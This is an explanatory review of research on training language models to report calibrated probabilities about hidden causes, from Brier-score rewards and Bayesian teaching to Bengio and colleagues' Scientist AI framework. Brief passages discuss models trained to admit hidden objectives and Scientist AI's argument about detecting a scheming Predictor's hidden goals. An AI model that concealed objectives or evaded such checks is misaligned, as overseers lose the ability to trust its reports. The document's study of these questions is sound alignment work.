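On HotpotQA, the Brier term removed nearly all of the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. The results on the other datasets matter more here, because training with the usual reward made calibration worse than in the original model, while training with the Brier term roughly halved the error. The skill therefore carried over to new subjects, though the remaining error, an average of 21 percentage points, is still large.

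The improvement on HotpotQA is also less impressive by the Brier score. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and states 0.62 for every answer would get a penalty of 0.235, and the trained model got 0.21. The trained model had learned something about which of its answers were right, but much of the gain came from matching its average confidence to its accuracy.

The Brier term in the reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When the researchers prompted the model trained with the usual reward to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

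A second set of models, trained on mathematics problems, showed a similar pattern, with a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. Outside mathematics, a short warm-up on written examples of uncertainty analysis reduced the error to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

All of these datasets have answer keys, which were needed to measure calibration. The experiments therefore support generalization to new subjects, but extending that result to causes nobody can observe is an extrapolation. The model also gives a probability for only one answer. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that a full distribution over possible answers would sometimes be more useful, but consider it generally impractical when there are very many possible answers.

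Other researchers have since tried different training signals, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) mentions three examples. ConfTuner fine-tunes models with a version of the Brier score, ADVICE trains a model to base its confidence on the answer it gave, and a third method calibrates confidence using wrong alternatives that the model generates itself.

### A failed attempt and a partial rescue

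Cacioli's own experiment shows how much the choice of training examples matters. If a model answers the same question ten times, the number of correct answers is a good guide to its reliability on that question, but ten attempts take ten times as much computation as one. Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to state a matching level of confidence in a single attempt. Before this training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers but got only 57.2% right.

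The training set came from 2,000 trivia questions, each of which the model attempted ten times. The target confidence was 5% for questions it never got right, 95% for those it always got right, and in between for the rest. Cacioli registered the method and the criteria for success in advance. Under the registered plan, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training it on wrong answers.

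The plan failed. Cacioli measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so that 0.5 is chance. This figure fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points. The plan had filtered out questions that the model usually got wrong, which removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model could fit the remaining examples by outputting 95% every time.

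Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The figure rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501. But the model learned to state only two probabilities. It gave 5% to about half of its answers, of which 22.3% were correct, and 95% to the other half, of which 77.1% were correct. It could separate answers that were more likely to be correct from those that were less likely, but its probabilities were far too extreme. If it had stated 22% and 77% instead, its Brier penalty would have fallen from about 0.206 to 0.175.

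The two values reflect the training data, because for 85% of the questions the model had been right either every time or never. Accuracy on trivia fell again, by 7.5 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam not used in training, rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. But the model had also changed the format of its answers, and Cacioli does not claim to know what caused the rise. The positive result needs replication, because Cacioli chose the rescue after seeing the failure and ran it on one model with one random seed.

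Although Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own samples and not from an external source of truth, counting the correct samples requires an answer key. A hidden cause has no answer key, so a trainer could only count how often the samples agreed with one another, and ten samples can agree on a wrong answer.

### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

In the pump case, a model must infer a hidden cause from evidence that arrives over time. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task of this kind, in which the hidden cause is a user's flight preferences.

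In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, and a simulated user then reveals which flight it would have chosen. The user's preference for each feature, which the model never sees, is one of five numbers from −1 (strongly prefers low values) to 1 (strongly prefers high values). The user multiplies each feature's value by its preference for that feature, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. The researchers used 624 simulated users, one for each possible combination of preferences except the one with no preferences at all. After each round, they tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

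A program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly because there are only 624 possible combinations of user preferences. It starts by giving each combination the same probability. Each time the user makes a choice, it rules out every combination that would have led to a different choice and divides the probability equally among the rest. It then recommends the flight that scores best under the average of the remaining preferences. Its accuracy was 58% after one round and 81% after five. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

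Off-the-shelf language models did much worse. Gemma 2 9B got 37% right after the first round and still 37% after the fifth. The best of the eight models tested, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%. Human volunteers who played the assistant went from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five made a meaningful difference.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 sample conversations. In one version, the assistant was an oracle that knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. In the other, it was the Bayesian Assistant, which made many mistakes, especially in early rounds. The models that imitated the Bayesian Assistant did better. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

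| Training | Flights, after one round | Flights, after five rounds | Hotels, after five rounds | Web shopping, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Oracle | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Training on the Bayesian Assistant likely works better than training on the oracle because the oracle's early recommendations depend on information the model can't have. In the first round, the right flight differs between users, and nothing in the conversation distinguishes one user from another. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendation depends only on what the model has also seen, so the model can learn the rule behind it. Qiu and colleagues tested two other explanations and rejected both.

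The last two columns show transfer. The hotel task resembles the flight task but has new features. Web shopping is much less similar, with real products, written descriptions, and users who have goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt in size XL. A Bayesian Assistant for it would be hard to write down, so the result suggests that a model can learn to update its beliefs where the calculation is easy and apply the skill where it isn't. Models fine-tuned directly on web shopping did better still.

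This training covered only recommendations, not reports of beliefs about the user. The researchers tested those beliefs separately by having the user ask questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" They recorded the probability the model gave to each of the five numbers, then calculated which flight it should recommend if it held those beliefs. These calculated recommendations were generally more accurate than the model's direct ones, and the beliefs of the models trained with the Bayesian teacher were the most accurate. Training on recommendations, which can be checked, thus also improved the models' reports about the user's preferences, as the hopeful view predicts.

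This does not show that the stated probabilities were calibrated, because the calculated recommendation depends only on the average of each distribution. A model that puts all its probability on a mild preference for cheap flights (−0.5) gets the same score as one that splits its probability evenly between a strong preference (−1) and none (0), though only one of them can match the posterior.

A follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence about the uncertainty itself. The Gemma model fine-tuned with the Bayesian teacher chose the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, against 69% for the model fine-tuned with the oracle. The first model also tended to be unsure when the Assistant was. The correlation between how widely it and the Assistant spread their probabilities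 over the three flights was 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the oracle model.

They also decoded each model's beliefs about the user from its activations and fed them into the Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. For the model with the Bayesian teacher, this raised agreement with the Assistant only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining errors seem to come from imperfect beliefs. For the model with the oracle, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which suggests that it did not fully use the information it had about the user.

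Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people state their preferences and choose flights. Every system, including the Bayesian Assistant, was less accurate than with simulated users, who always follow their preferences, because some of the people's choices contradicted the preferences they had stated. The original models did surprisingly well, since most people like cheap flights, but they did not improve over the rounds. The models trained to imitate the Assistant did improve, and they outperformed it. The Assistant permanently rules out any preferences that conflict with even one choice, so a single careless choice can make it rule out the person's true preferences. Applying Bayes' rule exactly gives the right posterior only if the assumptions about how the evidence arises are right.

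### Training models to report on themselves

Developers who want honest reports could also train a model to describe what happens inside it. Two studies tested whether such training generalizes.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make decisions for 100 imaginary clients, such as Macbeth, who was shopping for a condo. The researchers gave each client random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data contained 50 choices per client but not the weights. Common sense could not predict the weights, because a client was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

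After this training, the researchers estimated from new choices which weights the models were using, then asked the models in separate conversations to report them. The correlation between the reported weights and the estimated ones was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the weights, it was 0.10 and −0.01. The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half of the clients and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

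This also improved reports about decisions that the fine-tuning on choices had not covered. For 100 new clients, the models based their choices on their existing assumptions about what such a person would want. The correlation between the weights they used and the weights they reported rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models find the weights by introspection, and they tested only decisions that involve weighing several attributes.

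In a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Li and colleagues tested whether this kind of training generalizes further. They trained models to admit factual mistakes when asked, and found that the models also admitted more often to hidden objectives that the researchers had given them.

Both studies concern facts about the model itself, and the researchers could check its reports because they could work out the decision weights from its choices and had written the hidden objectives themselves. A crack, however, is a fact about the outside world, and a model could report its estimate perfectly even if the estimate is poor. Training in self-report might still help if it taught models to report whatever estimates they have of hidden causes, but neither study tested reports of such estimates.

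### When the truth never arrives

Suppose nobody ever opens the pumps, and the only training label is the verdict of a judge who taps the casing and listens. The judge says "cracked" with probability 0.7 if the casing is cracked and 0.1 if it is intact. Given the state of the casing, the verdict is independent of the alarms.

After two alarms, the probability of a crack is 0.64. The probability that the judge will say "cracked" is

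0.64 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.484.

If trainers apply the Brier score to the judge's verdicts, the expected penalty is 0.274 for a model that reports 0.64 and 0.250 for one that reports 0.484. Training therefore pushes the report down to 0.484. This reverses the model's best guess from cracked to intact, because the judge is more likely to call the pump intact even though it is more likely cracked. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.484 more precise.

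A trainer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. The probability of a "cracked" verdict is 0.1 plus 0.6 times the probability of a crack, so the probability of a crack is (0.484 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.64. The trainer can also make this correction during training by counting each "cracked" verdict as 1.5 and each "intact" verdict as −0.167, instead of 1 and 0. These labels average out to the true probability, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting 0.64.

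The judge's verdicts do not determine the probability of a crack unless the judge's error rates are known. If the judge never made a mistake, the probability would be 0.484. If the judge caught 70% of cracks and never reported one in an intact pump, it would be 0.69. Someone who trusts the alarm rates could use them to work out the judge's error rates, but could also use them to calculate the 0.64 without a judge.

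With several readings from each pump, a statistician might not need any known rates if they assume that alarms and verdicts are correlated only because of the crack. Under that assumption, the two groups of pumps found in the data are the cracked and the intact ones. But if a loose bracket both sets off the alarm and changes the sound of the casing, the same method will find the pumps with loose brackets, and those data alone would not reveal the mistake.

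The correction also fails if the alarm record influences the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge calls 10% of intact pumps cracked overall, but 30% of those with two alarms. The probability of a "cracked" verdict after two alarms is then 0.556, and the correction based on the overall rate gives 0.76 instead of 0.64. Human graders usually see much of the same evidence as the model, so such errors are probably common.

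### Substitutes for the truth

Trainers without an answer key can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. If only one answer to a question can be right, the probabilities of the different answers should not add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Their model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On other datasets the totals often exceeded 1, but by less than they did for the model trained with the usual reward.

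Other checks test how probabilities change with evidence. *Everything Is Prediction* describes two properties that any Bayesian predictor must have. First, the order of the observations must make no difference if the process that generates them has no order. The probability of a crack should be 0.10 after an alarm and a silent day, whichever came first. Second, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the predictor may hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is (the martingale property). After one alarm, the probability of a crack is 0.31. A second alarm (probability 0.385) would raise it to 0.64 and a silent day (probability 0.615) would lower it to 0.10, and the weighted average of these two values is 0.31. Language models pass such tests only in part, and their predictions often change with the order of the examples. The Gemma models fine-tuned on flights did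 better. Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the earlier rounds and found no significant change in these models' accuracy.

Training can also make models more consistent without their being given correct answers. Betz and Richardson (2023) studied small language models trained on artificial texts in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*. The models' degrees of belief were inconsistent at first but gradually became more coherent as the models trained on texts they had generated.

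Coherence is worth having because two probabilities that contradict each other can't both be right, but a coherent set of probabilities can still be wrong. A model that gives every pump a 0.1 probability of being cracked, whatever the alarms, passes both of the Bayesian checks. Even a coherent model that responds to evidence can be wrong about cracks. Suppose a model has the two groups of pumps reversed, so it believes that 90% of pumps are cracked, that cracked pumps sound the alarm with probability 0.2 and that intact ones do so with probability 0.8. It forecasts every alarm exactly as the correct model does, but after two alarms it puts the probability of a crack at 0.36 instead of 0.64. No amount of alarm data or consistency checking will expose the error.

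Delayed outcomes can expose it. Engineers could store the model's reports and score them years later, when the pumps are retired and someone takes them apart. They can correct for opening some kinds of pump more often than others, provided they choose at random within each kind. For example, if they open every pump with two alarms but only one in fifty of the others, each of the others they open should count fifty times in the score. The main drawback is the delay, because by the time the outcomes arrive, the developers may have replaced the model and the factory may have changed the pump. Trainers could speed things up by scoring today's probability against the model's probability next month, when it has more evidence. But unless somebody eventually opens a pump, this only enforces the martingale property, and the model with the groups reversed would pass.

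Simulations avoid the wait because whoever writes one knows the hidden causes. The flight task is an example, and the web shopping results show that what a model learns in a simulation can be useful elsewhere. A trainer could simulate millions of pump cracks, each with a correct label, then calculate the exact posterior for every alarm record and use it as the target. This would teach the model to report probabilities and not only best guesses.

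A model trained on simulations also learns their assumptions, which may be wrong. Suppose a model is trained on simulated pumps, 10% of which are cracked, and engineers then use it on a make of pump with only 5% cracked. After two alarms it will report 0.64, when the correct probability is 0.46. Here the alarm record contains a clue, since the alarm will sound on 23% of days instead of the expected 26%. Training on many simulations with different assumptions might teach the model to notice such clues and adjust. It could not teach the model which of two simulations is right when both produce the same alarms, so whoever writes the simulations still needs some evidence about real cracks.

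## The view that hidden causes should be written into the model as statements

A model trained on simulated pumps can learn about cracks because whoever wrote the simulation made the crack a variable. Some researchers would build such variables into the model itself. Every hidden cause that someone might ask about would have its own variable, named by a sentence such as "the casing is cracked", and the model would be trained to give each variable the probability that the evidence supports. People could then ask about a crack without first translating the network's internal numbers into words.

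The most developed version of this idea is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and others proposed in February 2025 as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals on their own. Scientist AI would explain the world from observations without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use the theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into definitions and theorems and sets out requirements that any implementation would have to meet. The paper reports no experiments.

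### Variables that are sentences

In this framework, a statement is a sentence, formula or piece of code that is either true or false. Each statement has a statement-variable, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a statement, even though nobody yet knows whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not, but adding context can make them statements, as in "Yoshua prefers the color red over others".

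A query is a request for the probability of one statement y given another statement x. For the pump, x might be "the alarm sounded on Monday and Tuesday" and y might be "the casing is cracked".

The answer depends on a prior, P₀, over causal models. A causal model is a program that specifies, for each variable, what causes it and how to calculate its value from those causes and some random noise. The description of the pump is a very small causal model, in which the crack affects the alarm and nothing affects the crack. The prior gives every possible causal model some probability and should favor those with short descriptions. If Dₙ is a dataset of n records, the target of training is the posterior

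Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

This amounts to computing the answer under every causal model and averaging the answers, with more weight for models that explain the data well. No computer could do this exactly for so many models, so a neural network called the Predictor approximates the average. Its answer to a query is Q(y | x). Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero if Q equals Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise, but they don't commit to a formula for it.

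They call the Predictor honest if its answers are meant only to match Pₙ. An honest answer can still be wrong, because Pₙ can be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad. The Predictor may account for how people will react to an answer, since a published price forecast can move the market, but no preference about the consequences may influence the answer. Developers therefore may not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers or use those effects to choose between versions of it. The paper's main safety theorem, which relies on this rule, is meant to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. It bounds the probability by the product of two numbers that nobody can yet calculate: the share of dangerous networks among untrained ones with a similar loss, and the largest factor by which training could increase that share.

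### "A wrote X" and "X is true"

Most of the text available for training consists of things people said, many of them false. A language model that learns to continue such text learns what people would write next, which is a different matter from what is true. Scientist AI would first convert every source into records of two kinds, a process that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization:

- A **factual observation** records a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone ran, or a proven statement.
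- A **communication act** records that a named source said something, along with where and when.

Anything that does not clearly qualify as a factual observation becomes a communication act. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record contains only the fact that the society made this claim in 2025, so the Predictor can learn from the record without learning that the Earth accelerates upward.

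A network trained on such records might still learn only who writes what. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a query involves somebody asserting X, the statement "X is true" must be among the hidden causes that the model uses to explain the assertion. Suppose X has a prior probability of 0.5, and source A asserts X with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The probability that A asserts X is then

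P(X) × 0.9 + P(not X) × 0.3 = 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60.

If training rewards the model for giving high probabilities to the records in its dataset, the record "A wrote X" raises the model's probability for X, because A is more likely to write X if it is true. The record would have no effect if A were equally likely to write X whether or not it was true, and it would lower the probability if A tended to assert falsehoods. The model thus gets a training signal about the truth of X even though the dataset contains only what A wrote. For example, if the probability that X is true and A writes it is 0.45, and the total probability that A writes X is 0.60, then by Bayes' rule the probability of X given that A wrote it is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

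### Independent and copied sources

Now suppose a second source, B, also asserts X, and B's probabilities of doing so are again 0.9 and 0.3. If B reached its view independently, the probability of X rises to

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.405 / 0.450 = 0.90.

If B copied A, B would have written X whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 0.75, and a thousand more copies wouldn't change it. A model that only learns which claims people repeat most often could easily miss the difference between copied and independent claims.

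The model may not know whether B copied A. A second trained model, called the Explainer, proposes hidden statements relevant to a query, such as "B copied A", and the Predictor then gives their probabilities. Suppose the prior probability that B copies A is 0.5, and that a copier asserts X exactly when A does.

| | Probability that both assert X | Probability of X if both do |
|---|---|---|
| B is independent | 0.45 | 0.90 |
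| B copied A | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Agreement is more likely if B copied A, so the two assertions raise the probability of copying from 0.5 to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.45) = 0.57. The probability of X is the weighted average over both cases, 0.57 × 0.75 + 0.43 × 0.90 = 0.81.

Further evidence about the hidden statement "B copied A" changes the probability of X. Suppose the two texts share a rare misspelling, which a copier would certainly reproduce but an independent author would make only one time in a hundred. The probability of copying rises to more than 0.99, and the probability of X falls from 0.81 to 0.75. The misspelling has nothing to do with X itself, so a model without a variable for copying would have no obvious way to use it.

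Silence can also be evidence. Suppose the probability of X is 0.5, and A, given the opportunity to assert X, would stay silent with probability 0.1 if X were true and 0.7 if it were false. If A writes nothing, the probability of X falls to 0.125. But the dataset lists only statements that somebody observed to be true, so it has no record of A's silence. To learn from what is missing, the model needs a theory of how the records came to be in the dataset. The framework therefore includes variables that specify which statement each record contains, and the posterior depends on how the data were selected as well as what they contain.

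The average is easy to calculate for two possibilities, but thousands of hidden statements have far too many combinations to add up. The Explainer instead proposes a small set of statements, and the Predictor samples whether each is true and answers the query on that basis. Repeating this many times and averaging the answers gives an estimate. For the two sources, B would copy A in about 57 of 100 samples.

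Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as a separate source of truth. If the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, averaging over hidden statements would give the same answer as querying it directly, whichever statements the Explainer proposed. An imperfect Predictor might give 0.90 when queried directly and 0.81 when its answers are averaged over hidden statements. At least one must be wrong, and training can help remove the contradiction. Bengio and colleagues expect the average to be the better answer in many cases, much as a sketch of a proof makes it easier to judge whether a conjecture is true. People can also read the hidden statements to see how the model reached its answer.

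### Too little data or too little computation

An answer of 0.81 may be uncertain because the data settle neither whether B copied A nor whether X is true. More computation cannot reveal whether B copied A. Learning that B did would move the posterior to 0.75, and learning that B worked independently would move it to 0.90.

The Predictor may also miscalculate 0.81. If it averages only ten samples, its answer will typically be off by about 0.02, while with a thousand samples the error will be about 0.002. More computation reduces this error without any new data. The error can be much larger in other cases. For example, mathematics determines whether a distant digit of pi is a seven, so the posterior probability is either 0 or 1, even if nobody has calculated the digit. A Predictor without time to calculate it should still answer 0.1.

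The framework lets a user ask about the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The prior, the data and the query determine the posterior, so a statement such as "the posterior probability of X is above 0.8" is either true or false. This one is true, since the exact figure is 0.814. If the Predictor gives that statement a probability of only 0.7, the remaining 0.3 is due entirely to limited computation. An engineer who got a similar answer about a pump would know to let the model calculate for longer before paying someone to open the casing.

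However, the same network produces both answers, and a network that miscalculates the posterior may also misestimate its own error. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work. Neither answer reveals a bad prior or a wrong assumption about how the evidence arises. If B's assertions have nothing to do with whether X is true, and the prior rules this out, more computation only brings the Predictor closer to the wrong number.

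### What the accuracy results cover

Section 4 of the 2026 paper argues that a Predictor trained this way would be accurate. The paper counts a statement as observable if someone might observe it directly or deduce it from other possible observations. By this definition, a crack is observable as long as someone might open the pump, even if nobody ever does. A person's intentions are unobservable, and the model can at best estimate their probability.

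A statement is deducible if the evidence gives it a probability of exactly 0 or 1. After two alarms, the crack is observable but not deducible, since its probability is 0.64. This difference matters for the four main results.

| Result | What it covers | Conclusion | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 4.14 | The queries that people put to the trained Predictor | Confident answers that the posterior does not support become vanishingly rare | On these queries, the Predictor converges to the posterior as training continues (Assumption 4.13) |
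| Proposition 4.16 | Observable statements that are deducible from the observed data | The Predictor's verdicts of "true", "false" or "unknown" approach those of the posterior with unlimited data | The posterior is the only minimum of the training objective, training approaches it, and the data are informative enough |
| Claim 4.18 | Posterior probabilities, including those of unobservable causes | The Predictor can determine whether the posterior lies in a given interval, with a margin for error | Assumption 4.13 and a bound on the Predictor's error |
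| Claim 4.19 | The Predictor as a whole | It is accurate: it approaches the posterior, interprets statements as intended and is rarely overconfident | Assumption 4.13, adequate understanding of language (Assumption 4.11), and enough data and computation |

Proposition 4.14 is about what the paper calls epistemic caution. At a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. For the pump with two alarms, where the posterior is 0.64, an answer of 0.97 would fail but 0.85 would not, even though it is also far off. A Predictor that answered 0.5 to everything would never fail, so caution is only one part of accuracy. The guarantee applies to queries as a whole, so a cautious Predictor may still be badly overconfident about a rare type of pump.

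Proposition 4.16 does not cover the pump with two alarms because the crack cannot be deduced, and Bengio and colleagues point out that most statements cannot be deduced either. Claim 4.18 does cover the pump, because it concerns how probable a crack is rather than whether there is one. Suppose the Predictor's answers are always within 0.05 of the posterior. If it answers 0.64, the posterior must be between 0.59 and 0.69, so an engineer who opens pumps above 0.5 can safely rely on it. If it answers 0.53, the posterior might be on either side of 0.5. The same reasoning applies to a question about someone's intentions, even though nobody will ever observe the answer.

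People would want this kind of belief report about a hidden cause, but most of the difficulty lies in Assumption 4.13. Given that assumption, Proposition 4.14 takes only a few lines to prove, because a Predictor within 0.05 of the posterior cannot fail at a tolerance of 0.1. The paper does not prove that training will bring the Predictor that close. Gradient descent may not find the posterior even when it is the objective's only minimum, and for most queries nobody could calculate the posterior to check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this by using "proposition" only for results that follow formally from their definitions and requirements, and "claim" and "assumption" for steps that rest on informal arguments.

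### Sorting records into facts and claims

A practical objection is that nobody has yet built the system that would contextualize the data. The paper specifies what the system must achieve but gives no algorithm. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system should treat a record as a communication act whenever there is doubt, that data quality checks can flag suspicious records, and that the Predictor should give less confident answers, or none, where errors would be dangerous.

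Treating doubtful records as communication acts does avoid the worst kind of mistake, which is recording a false claim as a fact that later evidence can't correct. Suppose a judge taps the casing of a pump that has had two alarms and calls it cracked. As before, the judge says "cracked" with probability 0.7 if there is a crack and 0.1 if there isn't. If the record reads "the judge said the casing is cracked", the probability of a crack rises from 0.64 to 0.93. If it reads "the casing is cracked", the probability becomes 1. If the alarm then stays silent for five days, the first probability drops to about 0.01, but the second stays at 1 because Bayes' rule can never lower a probability of 1.

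It is hard to decide what counts as a direct measurement. A thermometer can be faulty, and so can the software that logs its readings. The paper's example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", but elsewhere the paper calls for recording scientific theories as communication acts, so that the Predictor doesn't have to accept the current consensus. The designers would have to make this decision millions of times, presumably with help from an AI system that also makes mistakes.

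Philosophers disagree about whether some sentences, such as "torture is wrong", have a truth value, and a system whose variables must be true or false might seem to require that they do. Bengio and colleagues answer that everyone can agree on whether a particular person said that torture is wrong. They claim accuracy only for statements that have a definite truth value, and they don't promise that the Predictor would discover moral truths.

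### Whether "X is true" keeps its meaning

Sorting records more strictly makes another problem worse. If nearly everything outside mathematics and science is classed as a communication act, the model will train on few plain factual statements about, say, office politics or the condition of old pumps, and it might not learn what "X is true" means in those fields.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the model gets practice anyway, because "X is true" must appear among the explanations of every assertion of X. They also expect the truth to be a useful explanation, an assumption they call factual latent dominance (Assumption 4.10). Suppose A and B each assert a claim 60% of the time. If their assertions were unrelated, both would assert it 36% of the time. If each instead asserts it with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.3 when it is false, as before, and neither influences the other, both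 would assert it 45% of the time. The truth of the claim accounts for the extra agreement. A single fact can likewise explain what many people write in different places and languages. A model that treated those statements as unrelated would have to explain each one separately.

But something other than the truth can also produce agreement. People may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook, in which case "most educated people believe X" explains their writing better than "X is true". The requirement ensures that the model has a variable named "X is true", but not that the variable tracks the truth instead of a widespread belief.

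Proponents answer that the variable has to fit assertions of X as well as measurements, paraphrases, translations, and other statements that imply or contradict X. A variable with a hidden second meaning would clash with some of this evidence or need a longer description, which the prior penalizes. This seems plausible for words that people use often and can check. Ordinary text contains plenty of sentences like "everyone believed the pump was sound, but it was cracked", which make sense only if truth and belief are different variables. The answer is weaker for causes that people seldom discuss or that everyone gets wrong in the same way, and these may include many of the hidden causes people would most like to ask about.

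The design also makes this harder to learn than it would be for an ordinary language model. The paper argues that the Predictor could match current language models' linguistic ability, because the contextualized data contain all the information in the original text. But the Predictor would have to learn language from those data alone. It would not start from an existing language model, since such a model has already learned from raw text to imitate what people write.

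Researchers could test some of this before anyone builds the whole system. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they concern a fact or someone's claim, and checking that answers stay the same when the wording or language changes. They also suggest training an ordinary language model further on contextualized data. This would not reproduce the full design, but it could show whether contextualization improves accuracy. The experiment would be especially useful if it included claims that most sources get wrong but the experimenters can check, because the true answer would then differ from the popular one.

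### Learning causes without experiments

Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset, and observation alone often can't distinguish causes from effects. Suppose a pump's casing vibrates on exactly the days when its siren sounds. The siren might be shaking the casing, or the vibration might be setting off the siren. If the two theories fit the records equally well, more records of the same sort won't show which is right. But if someone disconnected the siren, the vibration would stop according to the first theory and continue according to the second.

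Bengio and colleagues' framework offers a partial reply to this objection, though they don't address it directly. The Predictor does not have to choose a single causal model. If the prior gives the two theories equal probability, the posterior will remain at 0.5 for each, and the Predictor should report a 50% chance that disconnecting the siren will stop the vibration. That answer is honest but not very useful. The paper also rules out causal models in which a cause comes later than its effect, so the records would settle the matter if they showed which came first.

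The dataset may also include the results of experiments. The Predictor does not act, but people or other software can run an experiment and add the result to the data for a later round of training. Records from one day with the siren disconnected could be more informative than years of ordinary records.

The accuracy results also assume that, as the dataset grows, it will reveal everything about the causal model that observable facts can reveal. A dataset without the right experiments may not do this. The framework also sometimes contains several causal models that no data can distinguish. In the paper's example, which is harmless, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds in one model, and the pounds determine the kilograms in the other.

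In more harmful cases, the prior determines the answer. Suppose the prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit in its description. If the theory that the siren shakes the casing is three bits shorter than its rival, it starts with a probability of 0.89, and records that fit both theories equally well won't change that. A user who sees 0.89 might well assume it comes from evidence about pumps, and would learn otherwise only by asking how much the answer depends on the prior.

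### Knowledge that never becomes a statement

The neural network inside the Predictor may also encode things that it never outputs as statements. If so, Christiano and colleagues' problem of eliciting latent knowledge would arise again for that network.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. The Explainer has to state the hidden causes behind an answer, the Predictor assigns each a probability, and those probabilities determine the answer. A false answer therefore tends to require other false answers. Suppose the Predictor assigned only a 5% probability to a crack in a pump with two alarms. If it also used the usual alarm rates and the 10% prior, its probabilities would be inconsistent, because those figures imply 64%. Keeping both the 5% and the alarm rates would require a prior of only about 3 cracked pumps in 1,000, which would conflict with the records of pumps that engineers had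 opened.

Such checks depend on enough records. A model that swaps the cracked and intact pumps is consistent and predicts the alarms perfectly, and only opening a pump would reveal the error. The checks also apply only to what the network states in words. Suppose a query includes a recording of the pump's vibrations, and the network's activations respond to a pattern in it that makes a crack 95% likely. No English phrase describes this pattern, so the Explainer never mentions it. If training has not connected the pattern to the word "cracked", the Predictor might still answer 0.31, based on a single alarm.

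Perfect training would remove the gap, since the exact posterior given the recording would be 0.95, but the results about limited training do not rule the gap out. The answer of 0.31 also satisfies the definition of epistemic caution, because it isn't confident. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may hold beliefs that no statement expresses, and that their design only partly solves the elicitation problem.

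They add that their safety argument doesn't need a complete solution. To cause serious harm, they argue, a hidden goal inside the network would have to show up in the explanations or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and they expect such patterns to be very rare among trained Predictors. That may reassure someone worried about a scheming AI, but the engineer with the cracked pump still gets an answer of 0.31 when the network had the information to answer 0.95.

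### Whether the impossibility theorem applies

Friedl and colleagues cite the 2025 version of Scientist AI as an attempt to build systems that are honest by design. They state that their results apply to it even though it is not an agent. Their theorems do not require a system to have goals in the everyday sense. They define an "agent" as anything that produces a rule for answering questions in each set of circumstances, and the Predictor fits this definition. The 2026 paper on Scientist AI, dated the month after theirs, does not mention the theorems, although Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers.

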